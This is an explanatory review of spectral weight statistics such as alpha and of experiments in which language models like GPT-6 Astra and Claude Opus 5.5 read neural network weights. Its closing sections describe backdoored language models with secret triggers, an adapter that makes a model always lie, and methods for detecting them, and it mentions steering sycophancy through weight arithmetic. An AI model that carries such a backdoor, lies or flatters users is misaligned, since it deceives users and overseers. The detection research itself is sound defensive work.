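The threshold also affects the result. Raising it to 2 leaves only the eigenvalues 2, 4 and 8, and alpha becomes 1 + 3/2.08 = 2.44. Most researchers leave this choice to WeightWatcher, an open-source program by Charles Martin that automates the whole analysis. Prakash and Martin (2026) describe its rule in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. For each possible threshold, the program measures the largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions, then keeps the threshold with the smallest such gap. In the example, the gap is 0.25 for a threshold of 1 and 0.33 for a threshold of 2, so the program selects 1.

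Four eigenvalues are far too few for a real fit. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, recommends at least 50, and found that changing the threshold moved the estimate of alpha for one typical network between 1.47 and 1.87. The estimate also becomes less reliable as alpha grows, and Martin and Mahoney trust only values between about 1.5 and 3.5.

### The claim that alpha measures training quality

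Martin and Mahoney fitted alphas of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02 to three layers of AlexNet, and they found heavy tails in nearly every large network they examined. In a theory they call heavy-tailed self-regularisation, they proposed that training imposes structure on the weights, much as an explicit penalty on large weights would, and that heavy tails are a sign of this. They also trained a small version of AlexNet with batches ranging from 500 examples per training step down to 2, and found that the tails grew heavier and accuracy on new images rose as the batches shrank.

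This developed into the claim that a well-trained layer has an alpha between 2 and 6. According to Prakash and Martin, 2 is ideal, values above 5 or 6 indicate a layer that is still close to random, and values below 2 indicate overfitting, meaning the layer has adapted too closely to the training examples. In other papers that use WeightWatcher, only values from 2 to 4 count as healthy. Estimates of alpha are imprecise over much of the range from 2 to 6.

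The main early evidence comes from *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020; journal version 2021), which compares several measures of hundreds of published models with the accuracies their developers reported. Within a series of good models, weighted alpha, the average of α · log λ_max over all layers, predicted accuracy better than alpha alone. Across 19 image classifiers of the ResNet type, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.89 in magnitude, compared with 0.79 for the average logarithms of the two norms. For a series of VGG models, an older and simpler type, the spectral norm did at least as well as weighted alpha.

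Alpha alone was more useful for recognising a badly trained model. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT2-small have the same architecture, but GPT was trained on poorer data. GPT had smaller norms, usually a sign of a better model. Its high alpha values indicated a worse one, reaching 12 in some layers, while those of GPT2-small were all 6 or below. Alpha hardly distinguished the larger GPT-2 models from one another, averaging 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 in order of increasing size.

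The study's broadest comparison covers 108 models, but Martin and colleagues included only architectures for which the measures correlated positively with test error. The comparison therefore can't show how often the relationship fails. They also advise caution when comparing very different architectures, and write that "we do not aim to evaluate a single model".

Later work has treated heavy tails as a goal of training. *HTMuon* (2026) presents an optimiser, a procedure for updating weights during training, based on the premise that heavier tails go with better models. Such a method can be judged by the accuracy of the networks it trains, whether or not alpha can rank finished networks.

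### Label noise, overtraining and privacy

Published models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show which difference affects alpha. Loftus changed one thing at a time. The first experiment trained small digit classifiers at 21 levels of label noise, from 0% to 100% of labels replaced by random ones, with three networks at each level. Alpha in one middle layer predicted accuracy on correctly labelled test images with an R² of 0.984, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The prediction for each noise level used only data from the other 20. The best norm reached an R² of 0.149. Loftus suggests that learning real regularities takes only a few strong directions in the weights, while memorising random labels takes many.

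In the second experiment, all labels were correct, and Loftus varied the networks' width and depth, the size of the training steps and the penalty on large weights. Across 180 combinations, alpha's R² fell to 0.167, slightly below the 0.219 for the overall size of the weights. The networks' accuracies were close together, which made prediction harder, but alpha also failed on a second dataset where accuracies ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%. Loftus concludes that alpha can detect bad labels but is not a general measure of quality.

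One of the control networks also contradicts the idea that an alpha between 2 and 6 marks a well-trained layer. Its first layer had an alpha of 3.5, even though the network was trained on completely shuffled labels and its test accuracy was 9.9%, no better than guessing. The estimator that Loftus used usually omits the added 1, but including it gives an alpha of 4.5, which is also within the range.

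Prakash and Martin used WeightWatcher to study what happens when training continues far too long. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of digits for ten million steps. It soon classified all the training images correctly, but its test accuracy rose only much later, a delay known as grokking. After about a million steps, test accuracy fell again, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The average alpha of two layers was 4.0 before the rise, 2.9 near the peak and 1.1 after the fall.

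Prakash and Martin's main warning sign was the appearance of "correlation traps". To find them, WeightWatcher shuffles the entries of a weight matrix at random and looks for eigenvalues far beyond the edge predicted by the Marchenko–Pastur law. Prakash and Martin found no traps before the fall in accuracy, but afterwards found an average of 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second. Shuffling rearranges the weights but keeps their values, so a trap comes from unusual values, such as an average far from zero. The example network is an extreme case because all four hidden weights equal 1, so shuffling changes nothing and the eigenvalue of 4 remains.

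Alpha was a less consistent sign. In the digit network, it fell below 2 just after accuracy had dropped, too late to predict the drop. In a small transformer that learned a form of addition, traps also appeared, but alpha rose as accuracy fell. Prakash and Martin also found an unusual number of layers with alphas below 2 in two of OpenAI's open-weight language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suspect that such layers could harm the models, but did not test this.

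Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, tested whether the spectrum reveals privacy risks. They trained 44 small networks on each of two datasets, then attacked the networks to find out which records they had been trained on. Stable rank correlated with the attacks' overall success at 0.87 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other. Alpha's correlation was inconsistent, at −0.08 and 0.61. Preen and Smith note that stable rank may mainly reflect network size, because larger matrices naturally have higher stable ranks, and they do not claim that it causes the leakage.

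### A quality measure derived from the final layer

These studies started with an observed pattern and looked for its uses. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, instead derived a measure from a statistical model of training. Mahoney is one of the co-authors. They asked how probable the correct training outputs are, given the activations that enter the final layer and averaged over the weights that this layer could have had. They then assumed that the actual final layer reproduces the training outputs exactly, with the smallest weights that can do so. Under this assumption, the training data drop out of the comparison between models trained on the same data. What remains, apart from constants, is

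F = (c/2m) · Σλᵢ − (1/2m) · Σ ln λᵢ + ½ ln(2π/c)

where the λᵢ are the m eigenvalues of the final layer's WᵀW and c is a positive number that the researcher must choose. A lower F should mean a better model. F is lowest when c = m/Σλᵢ, and at this setting it becomes

F = constant + ½ ln(A/G)

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean, the m-th root of their product. For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, A is 3.75, G is 2.83 and the ratio is 1.33. The lowest possible ratio is 1, which occurs when all eigenvalues are equal.

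Wilson and colleagues tested F on a large collection of image classifiers and found a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion weights. All three correlations have the predicted sign, but the evidence from language models is thin. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The models in each series also differ in size, so F may partly reflect size. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the version of F for language models is not strictly comparable between final layers of different widths.

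Among image classifiers, the measure did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers or for models that randomly switch off units before the final layer during training.

Wilson and colleagues also followed individual models through training and found correlations above 0.9 between F and test error. But they fixed c at its value from the point in training where test error was lowest, and finding that point requires the test data that the measure is supposed to make unnecessary. When they recalculated c at each point in the training of the image classifiers, the correlation was poor.

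It is also unclear whether these results support the claim about alpha. For a spectrum that follows a power law throughout, A/G is about 1.21 when alpha is 3 and 1.07 when alpha is 4, so the heavier tail gets the worse score. Wilson and colleagues use a different heavy-tailed distribution with several parameters. They prove that, under certain assumptions, F is lowest at an intermediate value of a quantity that combines the tail's heaviness with the eigenvalues' scale. Their results support the idea that the final layer's spectrum contains information about quality, but they don't support a rule that a smaller alpha is better.

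### Rescaling a network without changing its predictions

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) challenge the whole approach in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They argue that a measure of quality should give about the same value to any two networks that make the same predictions. Dinh and colleagues used this kind of argument in 2017 against another popular measure, the flatness of the training loss around a network's weights.

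The first part of the challenge is a theorem about networks of the form W₂ · ReLU(W₁x). Multiplying W₁ by a positive number b and dividing W₂ by b leaves every prediction unchanged, because ReLU(bz) = b · ReLU(z). But the eigenvalues of the first layer are multiplied by b², and those of the second are divided by b². Choosing b can therefore push the norms above or below any positive value. The same applies to measures that combine alpha with the size of the eigenvalues.

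In the example network, we can multiply the hidden weights and biases by 10 and divide the output weights by 10:

- h1 = max(0, 10·x1 + 10·x2)
- h2 = max(0, 10·x1 + 10·x2 − 10)
- output = 0.1·h1 − 0.2·h2

For x1 = x2 = 1, the hidden activations are now 20 and 10 instead of 2 and 1, and the output is still 0. No prediction changes, but the hidden layer's eigenvalues go from 4 and 0 to 400 and 0, and its spectral norm goes from 2 to 20.

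The theorem doesn't apply to alpha or stable rank, because multiplying all eigenvalues by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged. It is also a weaker objection to averages over layers than Mason-Williams and colleagues say. They write that averaging leads to the same conclusion, but Martin and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the norms. In the example network, the output layer's only non-zero eigenvalue is 5 before the rescaling and 0.05 afterwards. The product of the two layers' largest eigenvalues is therefore 20 in both cases, so the average of their logarithms doesn't change. Weighted alpha does change if the two layers have different alphas, because the layer with the larger alpha gets more weight.

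Rescaling can change alpha too if the factor b differs between hidden units. Suppose the hidden units are max(0, x1) and max(0, x2), so both eigenvalues are 1 and the stable rank is 2. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the predictions stay the same, but the eigenvalues become 100 and 1 and the stable rank falls to 1.01. In a larger layer, rescaling individual units this way would also change the fitted alpha, so networks with identical predictions can have different alphas. But ordinary training may rarely produce such lopsided weights, so alpha may still be useful for comparing networks trained in the usual way.

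### Replacing trained layers with random ones

To study alpha directly, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks to classify handwritten digits, each with five hidden layers of 512 units and an output layer. The average test accuracy was 96.8%, and each layer's average alpha was between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts. They then replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with the random weights it had before training (re-initialising) or with new random weights from the same distribution (re-randomising).

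| Layer | Average alpha after training | Change in accuracy after re-initialising (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | −39.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | −6.3 |
| 3 | 4.1 | −1.9 |
| 4 | 4.1 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | −1.7 |
| 6 (output) | 3.8 | −7.0 |

Re-initialising layer 3, 4 or 5 reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points and left most of the network's individual predictions unchanged, but alpha in the replaced layer often ended up far above 6, which is a bad value. Re-randomising any of the six layers reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, but some of the new random layers had good alphas of around 5. Alpha was therefore not a reliable guide to whether the network still worked.

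Untrained layers can have a good alpha by chance. Among 10,000 randomly generated layers of 512 by 512 weights, the median alpha was about 9, but 16.6% of the layers fell between 2 and 6, the range considered good. The share was about 6% for a layer type from ResNet34, an image classifier, and about 8% for one from a vision transformer.

They repeated the test on larger models by re-randomising each layer ten times. ResNet34 often fell to chance accuracy even when the new layer's alpha was between 2 and 6. The vision transformer, with 86.6 million weights, often kept most of its accuracy with alphas well outside that range. Two GPT-2 models, with 127 million and 774 million weights, also often lost little performance. Across these four models, the average rank correlation between alpha and performance ranged from −0.13 to 0.01.

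They could test both kinds of replacement on the language model Pythia-1B because its initial weights are public. The intact model predicted 47.7% of tokens correctly. With one layer replaced, average accuracy ranged from 32% to 43%, depending on the type of layer. The average alphas of the replaced layers ranged from 22 to 34, and none of these layers had an alpha between 2 and 6.

### Training with a fixed spectrum

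To test whether a network needs a good alpha in order to learn, which replacing a finished layer doesn't show, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained digit classifiers with fixed eigenvalues. Any weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the square roots of the eigenvalues and U and V contain directions. The researchers set Σ to give a chosen alpha and trained only U and V. Networks with alphas of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20 reached similar accuracies, about 90% for the highest range. This is the most direct evidence that a network can learn without an alpha between 2 and 6. All three groups did worse than normally trained networks, so fixing the eigenvalues hurt performance in every range tested.

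In another experiment, they set only the initial alpha and then trained all the weights. Networks that started with alphas between 1 and 3 failed to learn the task. Those that started above 6 learned it, and their alphas fell during training, though some remained above 6. Networks with standard random weights usually ended between 2 and 6. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that trained networks tend to fall in this range partly because of how people initialise them and partly because training makes the tails heavier. They agree with the original theory that training has this effect, but disagree with it about whether heavier tails indicate quality.

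### How far the objection reaches

The replacement experiments refute the claim that alpha shows how well a network performs, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that alpha detects training. A re-initialised layer is untrained, and a high alpha correctly reflects this. The network still performs well because that layer didn't need its training. Alpha mistakes about one untrained layer in six for a trained one, because its value falls within the range. But if the four 512-by-512 layers of an untrained digit classifier are independent, the chance that all four fall within the range is less than one in a thousand.

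Alpha also could not have passed some of the tests. A layer's original random weights and a new set of random weights come from the same distribution, so no statistic of that matrix alone could reliably tell them apart. Restoring the original weights preserves accuracy, presumably because the other layers adapted to them during training. When the researchers re-randomised a layer ten times, its alpha varied only by chance, so a correlation near zero is unsurprising. These results reveal a limitation of every measure computed from a single matrix, since a network's performance depends on how its layers fit together, but they don't show how alpha behaves among fully trained networks.

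The objection applies only partly to Wilson and colleagues' measure. At the optimal c, F depends on the ratio A/G. Multiplying all eigenvalues by 100 multiplies both means by 100, so the rescaling in the theorem doesn't change F. It does change F when c is fixed, as in the tests during training. Rescaling individual units can change F even at the optimal c. Suppose a final layer passes each of two hidden units to its own output with a weight of 1. Both eigenvalues are 1, so A/G is 1. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the eigenvalues become 0.01 and 1. A is then 0.505 and G is 0.1, so A/G is 5.05, although the predictions are identical.

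Mason-Williams and colleagues did not test F in their replacement experiments, so those experiments do not refute its correlations with accuracy. But equivalent networks can have different values of F, so the correlations must depend on the models having been trained in similar ways.

### A family of models and a single network

The two sides have mostly tested different claims. Martin and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues found correlations across groups of finished models, some of which share an architecture and a training method. Mason-Williams and colleagues showed that the eigenvalues of a single network do not establish whether it works well. Both results can be true, because a measure can correlate with performance across many models without reliably predicting the performance of any one of them.

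Even within a family, alpha's correlation with accuracy depends on how the networks differ. Alpha ranked networks almost perfectly when they differed only in label noise, but failed when they differed in size and training settings. An auditor with one unfamiliar model usually doesn't know which of these differences matter, and has no related models for comparison. The auditor could then infer little about the model's accuracy from an alpha of 4, since layers trained on meaningless labels can have a similar value.

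The measures are more useful to someone who trains many similar networks. Loftus recorded alpha for image classifiers trained with known amounts of artificial label noise, then used these values to estimate the noise in people's labels for photographs. The estimate was off by 3 percentage points when about 9% of the labels were wrong, and by 9 points when about 40% were wrong. A developer could similarly compare each new version of a model with earlier versions and with untrained matrices of the same shape. An unusual alpha would be a reason to check the training data or test the model again.

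## Reading weights directly, by eye and with language models

Alpha and similar summaries leave out almost everything that distinguishes one weight matrix from another. A person can read some of the individual weights with simple tools, and in November 2026 several research groups tested whether language models can read them too.

### Displaying the first layer

First-layer weights are the easiest to read because each one multiplies a known input. In an image network, a researcher can arrange a unit's incoming weights in the shape of the image and colour each one by its value. The weights of a unit that detects vertical edges then appear as a light stripe next to a dark one.

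The method also works for game boards. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, applied it to four networks that play simplified computer games on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell has five inputs, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each input feeds 32 hidden units. Goedecke measured the strength of input i as

sᵢ = √(Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ²)

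where Wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and drew one map of the board for each kind of input. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, and the "agent" map highlights the bottom row, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the map of moving objects shows the maze. The calculation takes three lines of Python.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, explain why the maps are so clear. The gradient for the weight Wⱼᵢ is δⱼ · xᵢ, where δⱼ measures how fast the loss changes with the total input to unit j. If the paddle never enters a cell, xᵢ is 0 in every training example, so the weight keeps its small initial value. Each map therefore roughly shows where one kind of object appeared during training. These networks also suit the method because 16,000 of their 17,253 weights and biases are in the first layer.

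### Why deeper weights are harder to read

A weight in the second layer connects two hidden units, so its meaning depends on what those units respond to. Hidden units also have no natural order. If someone reorders them and moves their incoming and outgoing weights along with them, the network computes the same function. In symbols, let P be the matrix that reorders the units of a hidden layer. The non-linearity g acts on each unit separately, so g(Pz) = P·g(z), and therefore

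W₂Pᵀ · g(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂ · g(W₁x + b₁)

Swapping the two hidden units in the example network changes the biases from 0 and −1 to −1 and 0, and the output weights from 1 and −2 to −2 and 1, but the network still gives the same output for every input. The units in a layer of 32 can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats such symmetries as a basic topic in the study of weights. The rescaling of units described in the previous section is another symmetry.

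A picture of a deeper weight matrix therefore has no meaningful layout, unlike a map of the board. Two networks trained separately on the same task also can't be compared weight by weight, because unit 5 in one may compute what unit 19 computes in the other.

### Multiplying matrices

A researcher can see how distant layers connect by multiplying their weight matrices. In the example network, multiplying the output weights (1, −2) by the hidden matrix, whose rows are both (1, 1), gives (−1, −1). Because this product ignores the ReLU, it describes the network correctly only when x1 + x2 is above 1, where raising either input lowers the output. When the sum is between 0 and 1, raising either input raises the output.

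The product is exact if no unit ever clips, and we can sometimes prove this from the weights. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, describe a task that required merging parts of two photo classifiers, each with 128 hidden units. The inputs to these units are never negative, and about 110 units in each classifier have no negative weight or bias. These units' totals can't fall below zero for any photograph, so the ReLU never changes them, and together the units reduce to one small matrix.

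Matrix products are especially useful for transformers, where an attention head uses its weights mainly in linear steps. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, summarises the standard analysis, which separates where a head attends from what it writes. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at two positions, the head's attention from i to j depends on

xᵢᵀ · (W_Qᵀ W_K) · xⱼ

and the information it copies from position j is W_O W_V xⱼ. The four matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O belong to the head. Multiplying W_O W_V from an early head by W_Qᵀ W_K from a later one shows how strongly the early head's output can influence where the later head attends.

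Researchers use such products to find induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After the sequence "A B … A", an induction head raises the probability of "B". It relies on an earlier head that marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so a large product of the two heads' weights suggests that they work together in this way. The product leaves out the normalisation between blocks and doesn't show how often the model uses the connection.

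### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new examples. The units normally stay in place, so a researcher can subtract the old weights from the new ones, entry by entry. When the example network is changed from XOR to ordinary "or", the only non-zero entry in the difference is a 1 for h2's output weight, so the output increases by h2. The reader must still work out when h2 is active to know which inputs this affects.

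Fine-tuning a large model usually changes many weights slightly. Developers often store the change to a weight matrix W separately as an adapter. The adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model adds their product BA to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 needs 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

Much of the difference may be unrelated to the behaviour of interest and reflect, for example, the topic or format of the training texts. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* isolates a behaviour by fine-tuning a model twice, once to produce the behaviour and once to produce its opposite, and subtracting one weight change from the other. The subtraction removes changes common to both runs. Moving a model's weights along the resulting direction can alter traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them.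 The paper also presents preliminary evidence that such directions can reveal a worrying trait as it emerges in training, before anyone has found an input that triggers it.

### Giving the weights to a language model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published on 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can read, repair and write the weights of other networks. They gave it the weights of small networks as lists of numbers and asked in plain language what each network did. They also had it write game-playing networks from scratch and edit 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. The edit raised Qwen's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%, mainly by stopping it from repeating itself until it ran out of space.

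Honnibal (2026) pointed out a day later, in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, that the experiments gave Astra different kinds of access. The table shows the experiments on reading.

| What Astra had to identify | Size of the network | Could Astra use Python? | Could it run the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game a network plays | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 games |
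| The shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | No | No | 3 of 3 shapes |
| A small language model's training language and copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 models |
| The more sycophantic of two language models | 270 million | Yes | No | 0 of 4 attempts |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Attention patterns only | 3 of 3 pairs |

Astra read the raw numbers without tools only in the two smallest cases. For the language models, it wrote programs that analysed the weights, as a human researcher would. When it repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

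Smaller language models can do some of this. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reported success with an open model that runs on a laptop. Goworek and colleagues tested that model more often. It named the right game in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 runs on networks with shuffled weights.

### What Astra reads in a game network

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days replicating the report. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 cases. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both did no better than chance, so the answers depended on the weights.

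They then trained networks on three games outside the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits moles that appear in nine holes. Astra found all nine holes in every run and named the game. An earlier version of the network, trained for much less time, used only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to choose the "do nothing" action.

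The second game was a reversed *Space Invaders*, in which the player is an asteroid trying to hit a spaceship. Astra correctly described a player moving down past moving hazards towards a target, but in all three runs it missed that the ship fires the hazards and named the game Frogger. In the third game, the player stays on the middle row and shoots up or down. Astra identified this in one of three runs. It inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, because both have strong weights but the player never leaves its row.

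Most of what Astra found was therefore in the input layer, where a person could also see it in the heat maps. More surprisingly, Astra did the arithmetic without tools. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) found a related ability. When they gave Astra the colour values of a picture as a plain list of numbers, without the width or height, it recognised the jack of spades.

The networks Astra writes are easier to read than trained ones. Its Breakout network has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are nonzero. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the network into a Python program without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. This is weak evidence that language models could translate trained networks, which use nearly all of their weights and follow no written plan.

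### Shuffling and reordering

Two controls help show what a reader relies on. The first is to shuffle the values within each weight matrix, which destroys the function the network computes. If the reader still gives the same answer, it must be using something else, such as the network's size or the typical range of its weights. The second is to reorder the hidden units, which moves the weights without changing the function. If the answer changes, the reader was relying on how the weights are arranged rather than on what the network computes.

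In the example network, swapping the hidden biases together with the output weights is a reordering, so the outputs remain 0, 1, 1, 0. Swapping only the biases is a shuffle and changes the outputs to 0, −2, −2, −3.

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) applied reordering to two networks of 105 weights and also reversed the signs of all weights into and out of half the hidden units. These units use the S-shaped function tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the two reversals cancel. Although every weight had changed, Astra described the same relationships with almost the same strengths, which went from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other. Its descriptions therefore depended on the function the network computes, at least in networks this small.

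### Does the answer come from the weights?

A language model that recognises a familiar kind of network can fill in the details from memory. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this by giving Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, the weights of image classifiers that had about 125,000 weights each. Claude recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes. But it gave the same answer for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food, which have the same number of inputs and outputs as the CIFAR-10 networks. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, and labelled its output for trees "frog".

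In another experiment, Ahmed changed the order of a CIFAR-10 network's outputs. Unlike reordering hidden units, this changes which class each output stands for. The output weights of such a network separate vehicles from animals, and Claude found the vehicle group in its new position. But it named the classes according to the dataset's usual order, so it called the outputs for cars and trucks "deer" and "horse". All nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong.

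Claude did read some information from the numbers. Some layers store a running estimate of the variance of their inputs, which starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each training step. Claude saw stored values near 0.729, which is 0.9³, and correctly concluded that one network had trained for about three steps. It also recognised that networks trained on Japanese characters had learned from greyscale images, although the prompt described the inputs as colour. Ahmed ran most tests only once. Following 125,000 weights through a network without a calculator may also be too hard for any reader.

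Kundu found the same mixture in a larger replication with Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu included ten networks with random weights as controls, and Claude recognised all ten as untrained. In all 15 runs on small language models, Claude also identified the attention head that copies earlier text. But it named English as the training language each time, although two of the three models were trained on Python code or on Japanese in Latin letters.

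Kundu's game networks took the 128 bytes of a console's memory as input instead of a board, so the input had no spatial layout. Claude still named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, though it may have used published lists of which byte stores each object's position. Claude also chose the more sycophantic of two language models in all six runs, a task Astra had failed without attention patterns. But Kundu had given Claude the model's vocabulary and token vectors, and the two studies differed in other ways, so the results don't show that Claude is better at reading weights.

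### Computation or access to the weights

Liu and Yang measured separately how much it helps to see the weights and to be able to calculate. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. The inputs included ten invented laboratory values, so medical knowledge could not reveal what the networks had learned about them. In some training sets, the researchers planted a relationship, for example by raising the risk of death whenever one value exceeded 6. Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. A relationship counted as recovered if the formula showed it with the right sign and at least half its true strength.

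| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator with the weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 2,817 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra read the smallest networks reliably. When the network had 3,457 weights, Astra's results varied widely between runs, and it found one of the two kinds of relationship in only one of three runs. In the failed runs, Astra wrote that it could not do the calculations it had planned. It worked out how the network behaved around one average patient and assumed that the same pattern held everywhere.

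With the calculator, a tool for running short Python programs, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs and reported none in 21 runs on networks without one. It did as well when the tool returned only the network's predictions as when the tool also held the weights, so query access was enough for these networks.

Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65. With the calculator, Astra found this group in all six runs, including three without the weights. A simple search program found nearly the same group in under a second, but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. The program's designers knew what kind of group to look for, while Astra had to plan the search itself.

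### Looking for poisoned models

An auditor may want to find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million weights to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra received the weights of a clean model and a backdoored one as text files and had to say which had the backdoor, without running any code.

Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when Goworek and colleagues added them only in a short final stage. Guessing would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time, and they don't count that result as good evidence. In a further test, Astra had to pick the malicious one of two adapters, for instance one that made a model always lie. It was right in 23 of 32 cases, which guessing would match or beat only about 1% of the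 time. It did no better than chance with adapters that contained a backdoor.

Astra never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. In the ten successful runs, it noticed that training had changed the vectors of certain rare tokens in the poisoned model but had barely changed them in the clean one. It concluded that these tokens were the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. Training leaves the weights of an unused input close to their initial values, which also explains the maps of the game boards. The difference in vectors shows that the two models were trained on different text, but not what behaviour the poisoned one learned from it.

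A language model trained to read weights may do better. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights to answer questions about transformers with only about 2,000 weights. They first tried to train it to predict a transformer's output in a single step. Its accuracy stalled at 45% on part of the calculation because it had learned a shortcut that did not use the weight matrices. When ordinary code carried out the non-linear steps and the language model only multiplied vectors by weights, accuracy rose to 99% on transformers it had not seen.

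To detect backdoors, they trained the reader on harmless faults, such as units that never activate, and then tested it on transformers with backdoors. They measured success by the probability that a backdoored transformer gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The reader scored 0.93 on one common type of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. A hand-designed statistic beat the reader on the common type in the mixed test, 0.93 to 0.89, but scored 0.45 on backdoors built to leave faint traces, where the reader scored 0.77.

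When the reader is set to catch 94% of the common backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean models. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one flag in 22 would be correct. The reader has to process every row of every matrix, which becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on a wider range of networks, from 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The ten reading tasks include finding induction heads and using only the change in a network's weights to name the concept that fine-tuning taught it. The researchers reordered hidden units so that the language models could not rely on remembered positions. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the networks, and the best scored 0.93 out of 1 on the reading tasks. But three Claude models did no better than guessing at judging whether a network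 lacked a skill or had it in a blocked form.

### What weight access adds to queries

Query access was enough in Liu and Yang's experiments because their networks were simple to test. With 20 inputs, there were only 190 pairs to examine, and the predictions changed smoothly, so a program could cover the important cases quickly.

Other small networks have properties that no practical number of queries would reveal. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani built networks that contain six counters and asked Astra when each output would begin to repeat. The answer can exceed 10¹³ steps, but each run Astra was allowed showed only 1,024 steps. Astra read the counters' periods from the weights and calculated the correct answer in all 20 cases without running any of the networks. Across all the tasks where the weights alone determined the answer, Astra was right in all 448 cases.

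The weights can also preserve information about the training data. In another of their tasks, a photo classifier stored the variance of each first-layer filter's output over its training photographs. If wₖ contains the weights of filter k and Σ is the covariance matrix of the colour values it reads, the stored variance is

vₖ = wₖᵀ Σ wₖ

Because vₖ and wₖ are known, this is a linear equation in the entries of Σ. Astra solved the equations for all 96 filters to learn how neighbouring colour values vary together, without seeing a photograph. It used the result to adapt classifiers to images with missing colour values and succeeded in 49 of 50 cases.

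Astra was less reliable when the answer depended on how a network treats real data that Astra could not see. It succeeded in 514 of 742 such cases, although it could write programs and run a network up to 50 times. For example, when it had to match a classifier's outputs to dog and cat breeds, it assumed that breeds with similar weights look alike, and often confused them. It failed in 41% of the cases where it never ran the network and in 20% of those where it did, though the tasks in the two groups also differed. On 15 hard cases with unseen photographs, the original Astra solved one and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 14.

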